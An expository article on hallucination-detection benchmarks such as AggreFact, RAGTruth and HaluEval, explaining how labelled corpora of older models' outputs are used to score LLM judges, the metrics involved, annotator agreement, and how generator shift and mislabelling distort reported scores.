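# Hallucination benchmarks labelled on older models, and the judges they validate

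## How a labelled corpus is used to check a hallucination judge

A hallucination is content in a language model's answer that the supplied source text contradicts or does not support. The problem arises wherever people ask a model to work from a document, such as to summarise a news story or answer a customer's question from a manual. Many commercial systems do this through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search step finds relevant passages and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. Checking every answer against its source by hand is slow, so developers use detectors, which are automatic systems that check whether an answer contains a hallucination. One common kind of detector is the judge, a general language model prompted to make this check.

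Researchers estimate how often a hallucination judge makes mistakes by comparing its verdicts with those of human readers on a labelled corpus. The corpus contains source texts and generator outputs, with labels marking the hallucinations. The judge's accuracy is its agreement with these labels, so the result depends heavily on which generators' outputs are included and how carefully people read them.

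### One passage and three answers

Take a short passage, invented for illustration:

The council closed Harwick footbridge on 3 March after engineers found corrosion in two of its eight cables. It expects to reopen the bridge in late June if the replacement cables arrive on time.

A user asks why the bridge is closed and when it will reopen. Three generators reply:

- Faithful: "The footbridge closed on 3 March because engineers found corroded cables. The council expects to reopen it in late June, provided the new cables arrive on time."
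- Evident error: "The footbridge closed on 3 March after a flood damaged its foundations. The council expects to reopen it in late June, provided the new cables arrive on time."
- Subtle error: "The footbridge closed on 3 March because engineers found corroded cables. The council will reopen it in late June."

Anyone who has read the passage will notice the error about the flood. The subtle error in the other answer is harder to catch because nearly every word in that answer matches something in the source. It leaves out the condition about the cables and so presents an expectation as a promise, which would mislead a reader planning an event by the river for the last week of June.

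The terms evident and subtle come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of answers from 2023 models. Each term applies both to text that conflicts with the source and to "baseless" text, which the source does not support. A wrong number or a misspelled name is an evident conflict, while a change of wording that alters the meaning is a subtle one. Invented details are evident baseless information, while inferred details and added sentiments are subtle. The line between evident and subtle is a matter of judgement. In one example, the source gives weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy as the period for a 3D ultrasound and weeks 24 to 30 as the time for the best pictures, but the model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32 for the best pictures. The annotators labelled this evident because the figures clash outright, though a hurried reader could easily miss it.

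### Unfaithful is not the same as untrue

An answer is faithful when the supplied source text fully supports it, whether or not it is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage which states that water has a smell. An answer that calls water odourless is then a hallucination, although it is correct. Conversely, an answer that repeats a mistake in its source is false but not a hallucination.

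*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the difference formally, treating an answer as a set of claims to compare with a reference text R. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if R does not provide sufficient evidence for at least one claim c (R ⊭ c). Under the factual correctness criterion, it is hallucinated only if R contradicts some claim (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some specific, checkable claim is false. The odourless-water answer fails both criteria. But because a text can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, the criteria give different results when an answer gets the main point right and adds something true that the reference lacks. For example, if the Harwick answer also correctly gave the year the bridge first opened, it would be unfaithful but factually correct.

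Valjakka and colleagues study questions with short reference answers, where the aim is factual correctness. For summaries and retrieval-based answers, the aim is often faithfulness to the source, and from here on "hallucination" means a failure of faithfulness. Corpora built for these tasks differ in how they treat true statements that the source does not support. Niu and colleagues label them as hallucinations but add a tag so that users can exclude them. Bao and colleagues have a "benign" category for additions that a reader would accept, and they count it as faithful when they score detectors. A judge with a strict prompt will therefore be marked wrong on a lenient corpus for verdicts that a stricter corpus would count as correct.

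### The steps of a validation

Researchers first choose source texts, give them to one or more generators with an ordinary instruction, and keep all the outputs. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call the errors in such outputs natural. They distinguish these from errors that researchers provoke, for example by withholding the context a question needs, and from synthetic errors, which someone writes or inserts on purpose. Natural errors are the closest to what users will meet, but researchers cannot control which kinds appear or how often. Collecting outputs this way also ties the corpus to its generators, because the labels apply to sentences those models wrote, and a new model will write different ones.

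Human annotators then read each answer beside its source, following written guidelines, and label what the source does not support. Usually at least two annotators review each answer, and another reader or a discussion settles any disagreements. The scoring that follows treats these labels as correct.

Next the researchers run the detector on the same pairs of source and answer, with the labels hidden, and compare its verdicts with the labels. Some detectors return a number instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. A cut-off picked to suit the test labels makes the detector look better than it is. To avoid this, Valjakka and colleagues divide their items into three parts, set the cut-off on two of them, apply it to the third, and repeat until each part has been left out once. A judge that answers yes or no needs no cut-off, but its developers can inflate its results in the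 same way by rewording the prompt until the test score improves.

The last step is to use the detector outside the experiment. A company uses it to stop bad answers from its product, or a leaderboard uses it to rank models that did not exist when the annotators labelled the corpus. The detector is needed because nobody has labelled all of those outputs, so its users have to rely on the published score as evidence that its verdicts are correct.

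### Reading the score

Suppose the annotators have labelled 100 answers, 20 as hallucinated and 80 as faithful, and a detector gives these verdicts:

| | Detector flags | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled hallucinated | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Labelled faithful | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

This is a confusion table, and all the usual measures come out of its four inner cells.

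| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity) | Share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags | 14/20 = 70% |
| Specificity | Share of faithful answers that the detector passes | 68/80 = 85% |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that really are hallucinated | 14/26 = 54% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of recall and specificity | 77.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2PR/(P + R) | 61% |
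| Macro-averaged F1 | Mean of the F1 for hallucinated answers (61%) and the F1 for faithful answers (88%) | 75% |

Some papers report error rates instead. The false-negative rate is one minus recall, 30% here, and the false-positive rate is one minus specificity, 15%.

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, is 82% in this example, but a detector that passed every answer without checking it would still score 80%. That detector would have a specificity of 100% and a recall of zero, so its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy on corpora where one label is much more common than the other.

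F1's weakness is that it changes with the share of hallucinated answers in the corpus. If half the answers are hallucinated, the same detector, still with 70% recall and 85% specificity, sees its precision rise to 82% and its F1 rise from 61% to 76%. A gap in F1 between an older corpus and a newer one may therefore reflect only a difference in how often their generators hallucinated.

It also helps to check which class a paper treats as "positive". In the tables above, hallucinated answers are the positive class. Bao and colleagues treat faithful answers as positive, so their "recall" is the share of faithful answers that the detector passes, which is specificity in the terms above. Balanced accuracy and macro-averaged F1 are the same under both conventions.

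### Whole answers and marked spans

Besides giving a verdict on a whole answer, annotators can mark spans, the exact stretches of text that the source doesn't support. A detector can try to find the same spans, and it is scored on how closely the characters it marks match the annotator's. Suppose that in the answer with the subtle error, the annotator marks "will reopen" and the detector marks "will reopen it in late June". The detector has marked 27 characters, including all 11 that the annotator marked, so its recall is 100%, its precision 41% and its F1 58%, although it would be counted as correct if only the verdict on the whole answer were scored.

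Both readings of that detector are fair. The error is a missing condition, so there are no words to mark and any choice of span is partly arbitrary. Scoring whole answers avoids disputes over span boundaries, but it also gives credit to detectors that flag a faulty answer for the wrong reason. A detector that flagged the flood answer because it wrongly treated the date as an error would score as well as one that detected the missing condition.

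Span labels are easy to convert into answer labels, but converting answer labels into span labels takes new work. The usual rule is to give the answer the most severe label found in it. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, collect a label for each sentence and apply this rule, so one contradicted sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. Long answers therefore have more chances to fail. Some evaluations still score whole answers even where finer labels exist. For example, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) computes all its metrics on whole answers, although annotators marked individual words in RAGTruth, one of its test corpora.

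### What annotator agreement measures

If two careful readers label the same answers and keep disagreeing, their labels are a poor yardstick for anything. Researchers therefore report inter-annotator agreement, often as Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement to expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and labels with no relation to the answers give about 0. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of 0.80 or more and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

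The correction for chance has a large effect when hallucinations are rare. Suppose two annotators label 100 answers and agree on 90 of them. If each marked 20 answers as hallucinated, and 15 of these were the same, then D_o is 0.10. D_e is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 would differ, about 0.32, and alpha is 0.69. If each annotator instead marked only 10 answers, 5 of them the same, they would still agree on 90, but D_e would fall to 0.18 and alpha to 0.45. It is therefore harder for annotators to show that their labels are reliable when the generator rarely errs. Cohen's kappa, a related coefficient for two labellers, also corrects for chance. Valjakka and colleagues use it to compare detectors with people and people with one another. The detector in the confusion table has a kappa of 0.49.

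Annotators can agree and still be wrong, so a high alpha doesn't show that their labels are correct. If both annotators overlook the missing condition in the Harwick answer, they agree perfectly in labelling it faithful, and a judge that spots the error is marked as raising a false alarm. Chen and colleagues note that even the most vigilant annotators can miss subtle hallucinations in long contexts. No agreement statistic can detect these missed labels, which are real hallucinations left unmarked, if every annotator misses the same ones.

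### The assumption behind reusing a score

Belikova and Rykov express a detector's published score as an average, over the benchmark's own distribution of examples, of how well the detector's output matches the label. They conclude that the score describes the pair of detector and benchmark. Anyone who then uses the detector on another model assumes that a score measured on one model's errors holds for another's.

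There are grounds for doubting it. Recall is an average over whatever errors the corpus happens to contain, and a judge may catch nearly all invented floods and few dropped conditions. If a newer generator makes errors in a different mix, the average changes while the judge stays the same. Specificity can move as well, for instance if the newer model paraphrases more freely and the judge mistakes loose wording for invention. Bao and colleagues argue that if models hallucinate differently, because of their training methods, data, architecture or size, then conclusions from a narrow set of older models cover only certain types of hallucination. The name for such a difference, between the generators behind a corpus and those a detector later meets, is generator shift. How much damage it does is an empirical question, and a low score on a newer test set does not settle it, since such a score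 can have three causes, alone or together:

- Harder errors: the newer generators make a larger share of mistakes that the judge tends to miss, in which case the older score really does overstate how well it judges them.
- More complete labels: the newer annotators found hallucinations of a kind that earlier ones left unmarked, so the judge now loses marks for oversights that the older corpus never charged to it, a reason for *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) to caution against treating benchmark annotations as fixed oracles.
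- Deliberate choice of hard cases: the builders kept mainly contested cases, outputs on which several detectors give conflicting verdicts, as Bao and colleagues did for FaithBench, and the score then leaves open how the judge would do on the same generators' ordinary output.

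## AggreFact: detector scores sorted by the age of the summarizer

Before ChatGPT was released, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) suspected in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that detectors were mostly getting better at catching the mistakes of already outdated summarization models. To test this, they pooled nine labelled datasets into one corpus, AggreFact, and sorted its summaries by the age of the model that wrote them.

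### Nine datasets, three ages

All nine datasets pair news articles with machine-written summaries and human labels. The articles come from two collections, which Tang and colleagues keep apart throughout. CNN/DailyMail summaries run to several sentences and stay fairly close to the article's wording, while XSum summaries are single sentences that paraphrase heavily. The generators fall into three age groups:

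- Old: mostly models of 2017 and 2018, such as the pointer-generator network.
- Early Transformer: the first summarizers built on the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. BERTSum and GPT-2, both from 2019, are typical.
- State of the art: BART, PEGASUS and T5, which their developers trained on very large bodies of text and then fine-tuned on example summaries.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail, validation | CNN/DailyMail, test | XSum, validation | XSum, test |
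|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 2,297 | 2,166 | 500 | 430 |
| Early Transformer | 275 | 375 | 500 | 423 |
| State of the art | 459 | 559 | 777 | 558 |

Old models wrote 70% of the CNN/DailyMail test summaries, so a detector's overall score there depended mainly on how it handled them.

The comparison covers five trained detectors and four judges. DAE checks each grammatical link between words in the summary against the article. QuestEval and QAFactEval generate questions and compare the answers in the summary with those in the article. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv use a model trained to recognise whether one sentence follows from another. The judges are ChatGPT under four different prompts. It answers yes or no (ZS), answers yes or no after step-by-step reasoning (CoT), gives a score from 0 to 100 (DA) or gives one to five stars (Star).

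In the main comparison, Tang and colleagues used the validation summaries to set a cut-off for each detector that returns a number, with a separate cut-off for each dataset and age group. They then applied these cut-offs to the test summaries. For each age group, they averaged balanced accuracy over the datasets, weighting each dataset by its size.

### Scores by age

| Balanced accuracy (%) | CNN/DM, old | CNN/DM, early Transformer | CNN/DM, state of the art | XSum, old | XSum, early Transformer | XSum, state of the art |
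|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 69.7 | 67.9 | 59.4 | – | – | 73.1 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 59.7 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 76.5 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 51.4 | 56.1 |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 69.8 | 70.3 | 67.5 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 69.1 | 61.6 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| ChatGPT-ZS | 74.3 | 64.5 | 66.2 | 60.1 | 69.2 | 62.6 |
| ChatGPT-CoT | 66.7 | 60.4 | 49.7 | 50.1 | 60.9 | 56.0 |
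| ChatGPT-DA | 71.0 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 61.5 | 65.6 | 53.6 |
| ChatGPT-Star | 71.2 | 65.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 | 70.6 | 57.7 |

(DAE has no score on the older XSum summaries because its developers trained it on labels from that dataset.)

On CNN/DailyMail, all nine detectors score lower on the state-of-the-art summaries than on the old ones. The trained detectors lose 10 points on average and the judges lose 16, which leaves two of the judges no better than chance.

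The claim about progress is based on comparing detectors with one another. QAFactEval is newer than QuestEval and leads it by 15 points on the old CNN/DailyMail summaries, but trails it by 2 points on the state-of-the-art summaries. The pooled score alone would show a large advance, even though nearly all of it was on summaries from models that few people still had reason to check.

XSum shows no such decline. Averaged over the eight detectors with scores in every column, balanced accuracy is 58% on summaries from old models, 63% on those from early Transformers and 60% on those from the newest models.

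The ranking of detectors is much less certain than the drop in their scores on CNN/DailyMail. When Tang and colleagues rescored the state-of-the-art summaries with one cut-off per detector, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0% on CNN/DailyMail, moving from first among the trained detectors to last, while QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. ChatGPT-ZS has no cut-off, but its score still fell from 66.2% to 56.3%, presumably because the team pooled the summaries this time instead of averaging scores across datasets.

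### Which errors the detectors catch

Four of the nine datasets label the kind of mistake a summary contains, and Tang and colleagues mapped those labels onto a common scheme. An intrinsic error misrepresents something in the article, and an extrinsic error adds something not in the article. Either kind can occur in a noun phrase, in a predicate (the verb and the words tied to it) or in a whole sentence. Their example of an extrinsic noun-phrase error is a summary in which a magnitude-7.5 earthquake halts shale gas drilling in Lancashire.

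On CNN/DailyMail, every detector caught extrinsic noun-phrase errors more often than intrinsic ones. The gap was widest for QAFactEval, which caught 79% of the extrinsic errors and 56% of the intrinsic ones. On XSum, QAFactEval caught only 55% of the extrinsic noun-phrase errors but 67% of the intrinsic ones, so an error's type is a poor predictor of how hard it is to catch in another collection.

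These figures measure only recall, so a detector that flags nearly everything scores well. ChatGPT-CoT caught between 77% and 94% of each type of error on XSum. Most of those errors came from the two older groups of generators. On the old XSum summaries, ChatGPT-CoT's balanced accuracy was 50.1%, so it must have flagged faithful summaries about as often as hallucinated ones.

The mix of error types changed too little between older and newer summarizers to account for the fall in detector scores. Tang and colleagues found that extrinsic errors made up about half of the total on CNN/DailyMail, decreasing slightly from old models to newer ones, and a steady 70% on XSum. QAFactEval's recall on CNN/DailyMail averages about 73% for extrinsic errors and 55% for intrinsic ones. If ten in every hundred errors switched from extrinsic to intrinsic, its recall would drop by less than 2 points and its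 balanced accuracy by less than 1, whereas the actual fall from old to state-of-the-art summaries is almost 19.

If the newer errors are harder to detect, they are harder within each type. AggreFact can't show whether they are, because about 90% of the summaries in the recall analysis come from the two older groups, and the team had too few labels to divide the results by age.

### What the comparison holds constant

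Differences between annotators might explain the lower scores, but a deliberate choice of hard examples does not, because AggreFact reuses existing datasets without picking out contested cases. Some of the nine teams used crowd workers, while others used trained annotators or did the labelling themselves, and their rules varied. Cao'22 and CLIFF have a separate label for details that are true but unsupported, while XSumFaith does not. Among summaries that appeared in two datasets, Tang and colleagues found 100 with conflicting labels, 98 of them between FRANK and XSumFaith, and resolved the conflicts by their own judgement.

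The comparison by age is almost useless on XSum, because all the old and early Transformer summaries come from XSumFaith and all the state-of-the-art ones come from four other datasets. Different annotators therefore labelled the state-of-the-art summaries, using different rules. This makes the flat XSum scores weak evidence that the summarizer's age has no effect.

CNN/DailyMail allows a fairer test, because three of its datasets (FRANK, SummEval and Polytope) contain summaries from all three age groups, labelled under one set of rules. In FRANK, the trained detectors average 71% on old summaries and 61% on state-of-the-art ones, while ChatGPT-ZS falls from 69% to 52%. The team had only 75 validation summaries for setting FRANK's state-of-the-art cut-offs, so poor cut-offs could have lowered the trained detectors' scores, but ChatGPT-ZS answers yes or no and needs no cut-off. SummEval is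 less clear, because its trained detectors also lose 10 points on average but SummaC-Conv and ChatGPT-ZS improve. Polytope has only 34 state-of-the-art test summaries, and every score on them is a whole multiple of 1/34, which suggests that all 34 have the same label, in which case balanced accuracy is meaningless.

FRANK is good evidence that the age of the generator matters even when the annotators stay the same. It does not show how much of the fall in detector scores comes from harder errors, because wrong labels lower measured accuracy more when hallucinations are rare. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and passes 80% of faithful summaries, and annotators wrongly mark 5% of the faithful summaries as hallucinated. If 40% of the summaries really are hallucinated, the detector's measured balanced accuracy is 78%. If only 10% are, the same detector scores 71% even though the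 errors are no harder, because almost a third of the "hallucinated" labels are now mistakes.

Hallucinations are rare in the newest CNN/DailyMail summaries, at 10% of the test set according to *MiniCheck* (2024), which reused them. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) manually checked cases where GPT-4 disagreed with AggreFact's label, and puts the share of mislabelled samples at 6% or more. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected labels in a sample of AggreFact and removed ambiguous cases. Its CNN/DailyMail sample started with 47 summaries under each label and ended with 62 under one and 21 under the other. The XSum sample changed far less, from 50 under each label to 42 and 49.

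### The newest split after ChatGPT

Tang and colleagues recognized that the summarizers in their top category would become outdated. They cited work showing that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models, and that existing detectors could not reliably find the errors in them. They asked for labelled summaries from large language models and for "living" benchmarks that researchers would keep updating. The version they presented at a conference in 2023 included ChatGPT as a detector, but the corpus contained none of its summaries.

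*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) lists AggreFact among the corpora that may be less relevant to current models because their summaries predate ChatGPT. The paper still uses AggreFact's state-of-the-art split as one of four tests for judges.

The split is now used mainly as part of LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced with *MiniCheck*. LLM-AggreFact began with ten human-labelled datasets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth. Most of the datasets contain answers from language models or AI search engines. The benchmark includes only the state-of-the-art summaries from AggreFact, because Tang and colleagues had found these harder to check. In LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the maintainers describe the collection as up to date, with expert labels "over strong LLM outputs". That description does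 not fit the AggreFact portion, whose summaries come from BART, PEGASUS and T5 and where crowd workers supplied some of the labels.

Researchers still rely on the benchmark. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses it to test a small detector for retrieval-based answers. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) uses Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and cites that model's top ranking on the benchmark. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, November 2026) reports results on all 29,320 test claims. The leaderboard's main score is the unweighted mean of eleven balanced accuracies, so the two AggreFact columns carry 18% of the weight but contain under 4% of the claims.

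Scores in those columns have hardly changed. The table compares GPT-4 in early 2024, an open model from 2025 and the system with the best published average in November 2026. WiCE consists of sentences from Wikipedia, and ClaimVerify consists of answers from AI search engines.

| Balanced accuracy (%) | AggreFact, CNN/DM | AggreFact, XSum | WiCE | ClaimVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (*MiniCheck*) | 66.7 | 76.5 | 80.4 | 67.6 |
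| Qwen3-32B (*HalluGuard*) | 69.1 | 76.3 | 80.6 | 73.3 |
| nimble-v4-max (Hobbs and Hinson) | 67.6 | 78.6 | 87.1 | 75.9 |

The CNN/DailyMail column is poorly suited to detecting progress because only 57 of its 558 summaries are labelled "unsupported". Catching or missing one of them changes balanced accuracy by almost a percentage point. Hobbs and Hinson claim the column's best score, 76.45%, for GauntletScore, a system their company sells, but their 95% interval runs from 69.8% to 83.0%. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of the commercial models inside it, used alone, caught 21 and passed 97% of the faithful summaries.

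A 2026 model missed 36 of 57 labelled errors, which could reflect a serious weakness in the model or wrong labels. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of their system's advantage to reading long summaries one sentence at a time. That would make the misses real, but AI agents did the error analysis behind this explanation and no person checked it. If 20 of the 57 summaries were in fact faithful, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 65% and a balanced accuracy of about 82%.

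## RAGTruth and HaluEval: corpora labelled on the models of 2023

RAGTruth and HaluEval, both built with the models of 2023, supplied the labelled output from large language models that Tang and colleagues had asked for. For RAGTruth, people marked the hallucinations in six models' responses to ordinary requests. Most of HaluEval was instead made by instructing ChatGPT to write false answers, so nobody had to look for the errors.

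### Six generators and three tasks

Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses to 2,965 requests, one from each of six generators: GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 in their June 2023 versions, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The requests belong to three tasks:

- Question answering: the generator receives a question about daily life and three retrieved passages.
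- Summarization: it receives a news story, either from CNN/DailyMail or from more recent coverage.
- Data-to-text writing: it receives a restaurant's or bar's Yelp record, with fields such as parking and WiFi and up to three customer reviews, and writes an overview of the business.

The prompts were plain. Those for question answering and data-to-text writing told the generator to use only the supplied material.

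RAGTruth's annotators held degrees in English, communications or a related field, and earned $25 an hour. Each saw a source and all six responses on one page, marked the unsupported spans and assigned each span a type. Two annotators independently labelled every response, and they agreed on 91.8% of responses and 78.8% of spans. A third review followed when their labels differed considerably.

These raw rates are not corrected for chance. If each annotator marked about 43% of responses as hallucinated, the same share as in the final labels, the first rate corresponds to an alpha of about 0.83. The labels may be less reliable for the best generators. Only 14% of GPT-4's responses carry a hallucination label, and at that rate the same raw agreement would give an alpha of about 0.65. Niu and colleagues do not report agreement for each generator.

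### The four types in practice

These examples of RAGTruth's four types all come from the data-to-text task:

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | The record has "false" under reservations | The restaurant takes reservations |
| Subtle conflict | A reviewer struggled to get a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
| Evident baseless information | The record lists takeout | Customers can have takeout or delivery |
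| Subtle baseless information | A reviewer praises the happy hour | The happy hour runs daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

The annotators called the invented opening times subtle, although these are at least as specific as the invented delivery service. Another example of subtle baseless information changes a recipe's onions to "cooked onions", which departs much less from the source.

### How blatant the errors were

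The paper shows the share of each type only in a chart without numbers. Its text adds that baseless information was much more common than conflict, and that evident errors made up a significant portion of both. The detection results allow a closer estimate. They give the share of hallucinated text, measured in characters, that three detectors managed to mark:

| Share of text marked (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned |
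|---|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | 35.3 | 66.3 | 38.3 |
| Subtle conflict | 11.5 | 63.4 | 2.5 |
| Evident baseless information | 36.2 | 60.4 | 55.8 |
| Subtle baseless information | 25.4 | 49.8 | 52.9 |
| All types | 35.3 | 60.9 | 50.2 |

Each figure in the bottom row is the average of the four above it, weighted by the amount of text of each type. GPT-3.5-turbo's average is almost as high as its two figures for evident errors, so subtle errors must make up less than a tenth of the marked text in the test set. If they made up a fifth, the average could be at most 34%.

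This supports the view that the hallucinations of 2023 were mostly blatant, with two reservations. An error labelled "evident" can still be easy to miss. In one example, the source says that most of 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road, but the summary says that a team airlifted them. The more serious reservation is that annotators may have labelled few errors as subtle either because there were few or because they missed many.

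The hallucination rates show much larger differences between generators than the phrase "models of 2023" suggests.

| Responses with a hallucination (%) | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarization | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 28 | 8 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | 26 | 6 | 14 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32 | 84 | 22 | 47 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 95 | 31 | 57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 86 | 46 | 62 |
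| Mistral-7B | 38 | 93 | 65 | 66 |
| All six | 29 | 69 | 30 | 43 |

(For GPT-4 in question answering, the paper prints 48 hallucinated responses, but its totals add up only with 42, which is the number behind the 4% here.)

The four open models produced 93% of the 14,289 marked spans, and GPT-4 produced 3%. A detector's recall on RAGTruth is therefore mostly its recall on the errors of Llama 2 and Mistral.

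Many of GPT-4's 485 spans also depend on a labelling convention. Some fields in the Yelp records are empty, and the generators often treated an empty field as a "no", writing, for instance, that a bar has no outdoor seating. Niu and colleagues count this as evident baseless information and tag it so that users can exclude it. These cases make up 209 of GPT-4's spans, or 43%, against 11% for all six generators together. Anyone who reads an empty field as "no" would therefore count only 276 error spans for GPT-4, the strongest generator in the corpus and the one most like the models that people use detectors on today.

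### Scores on the original labels

To test detectors, Niu and colleagues set aside 450 of the sources and all 2,700 of their responses. They prompted GPT-4-turbo to list any hallucinated spans in each response, and they fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the rest of the corpus. Kovács and Recski (*LettuceDetect*, 2025) later trained a far smaller model (396 million parameters) to classify each word or part of a word as supported or hallucinated. They compared it with RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that had the best published score.

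| Score on whole responses (%) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 97.9 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 41 | 69 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 80.7 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87 | 84 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 78.1 | 80.4 | 79.2 | 90 | 84 |
| RAG-HAT | 80.8 | 87.3 | 83.9 | 94 | 87 |

The values in the last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall and do not appear in the papers. The published figures are consistent with a test set containing 943 hallucinated responses.

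GPT-4-turbo missed almost no hallucinated responses because it flagged nearly three-quarters of all responses. In data-to-text writing its recall was 100% and its precision 64.3%, exactly what it would get by flagging all 900 responses. The fine-tuned detectors had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of examples labelled under the same rules, while GPT-4-turbo had only a prompt, though the prompt did explain how to treat empty fields.

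A rule that ignored the text, flagging every response from Llama 2 or Mistral and passing every response from OpenAI's models, would do almost as well as the judge, with an F1 of about 62% and a balanced accuracy of about 68%. A fine-tuned detector could partly learn this shortcut from the style of the weaker models, but would lose the benefit on a model that wrote differently.

Niu and colleagues do not report detection scores for each generator, but one of their experiments allows a rough estimate for two pairs of generators. For each test source, they took two responses from generators with similar error rates and kept one in which the fine-tuned Llama detected no hallucination, choosing at random if both qualified. With Llama-2-7B and Mistral, this cut the share of hallucinated responses from 52.4% to 19.3%, though neither response qualified for 122 of the 450 sources. With GPT-3.5-turbo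 and GPT-4, it cut the share from 9.8% to 4.8%, and nearly every source had a response that qualified. From these figures, the detector missed roughly a fifth of the hallucinated responses from the two open models but between two-fifths and a half of those from the two OpenAI models. The second estimate rests on only about 20 missed responses. Even so, the difference is direct evidence of generator shift within one corpus, with the same annotators and tasks.

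The breakdown by error type suggests that the two kinds of detector would respond differently to subtler errors. The fine-tuned Llama marked 2.5% of the text labelled as subtle conflict, while GPT-4-turbo marked 63.4%, almost as much as for evident conflict. Llama probably had few subtle conflicts to learn from in the training data, and the test set contained so few that the 2.5% is uncertain. GPT-4-turbo achieved its recall by marking far too much text, and only 18% of what it marked was hallucinated according to the labels. Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect without the type labels and do not report its recall by type.

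Scores have improved little since the first fine-tuned model. LettuceDetect is about a thirtieth the size of the original Llama, and its F1 is half a point higher. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B has since reached 81.8%. Summarization remains the weakest task for all the fine-tuned detectors in the table, with recall between 55% and 60%.

The labels may partly explain the low scores. Annotators marked hallucinations in 62% of Llama-2-7B's responses across the corpus but in only 52% of those in the test set. Mistral's rate drops from 66% to 58%, and both OpenAI models show a similar decline. Choosing 450 sources at random would very rarely produce gaps this large. Either the choice was not fully random, or the annotators missed more of the errors in the test set, in which case detectors lose points for finding them. Researchers who later reread RAGTruth found hallucinations that its annotators had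 missed.

### HaluEval's errors written to order

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval* from existing collections of questions, conversations and news summaries, taking 10,000 examples of each. They had ChatGPT write errors deliberately, which avoided the work of finding them. For each question, they gave ChatGPT relevant background text and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The instruction described four ways to do so: contradict the background text, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a false inference. ChatGPT wrote two false answers under different versions of the instruction, then chose the more plausible one. For example, the right answer to a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972 is "Conservative", and the false answer is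 "Labour Party".

Li and colleagues test a judge by showing it either the right answer or the false one, chosen at random. The right answers came with the original collections, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones. These are labelled false because ChatGPT was told to make them false, and no annotator checked whether it had. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of these answers depends on how well ChatGPT followed a complicated instruction.

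HaluEval also contains 5,000 natural ChatGPT replies to general requests. Three people labelled each reply, using search engines to check facts, and the majority decided. They found hallucinations in 19.5% of the replies, and their agreement was high (a kappa of 0.81). Li and colleagues had sampled three replies to each request and kept the requests where the replies differed most, expecting more hallucinations there, so the 19.5% is not ChatGPT's ordinary error rate.

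As a judge, ChatGPT was 62.6% accurate on the questions and 58.5% on the summaries. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that their false answers were hard to recognise. But the question score does not measure faithfulness, because ChatGPT had no source text to check the answers against. Its accuracy on the questions rose to 76.8% when Li and colleagues supplied relevant facts from Wikipedia. On the natural replies it scored 79.4%, slightly below the 80.5% that a detector would score by passing every reply.

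### Telling invented errors from natural ones

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from natural output partly because they expected artificial hallucinations to differ from the errors generators make unprompted. A RAGTruth response averages 131 words, and a hallucinated one contains about two marked spans, so a detector has to find a fault in text that is mostly sound. In HaluEval's questions, the false answer is often a name or a short phrase. HaluEval's instruction also fixes in advance which kinds of error appear, and the random choice between right and false answers makes about half the items hallucinated. In RAGTruth, the kinds of error and the share of hallucinated responses depend on the generators.

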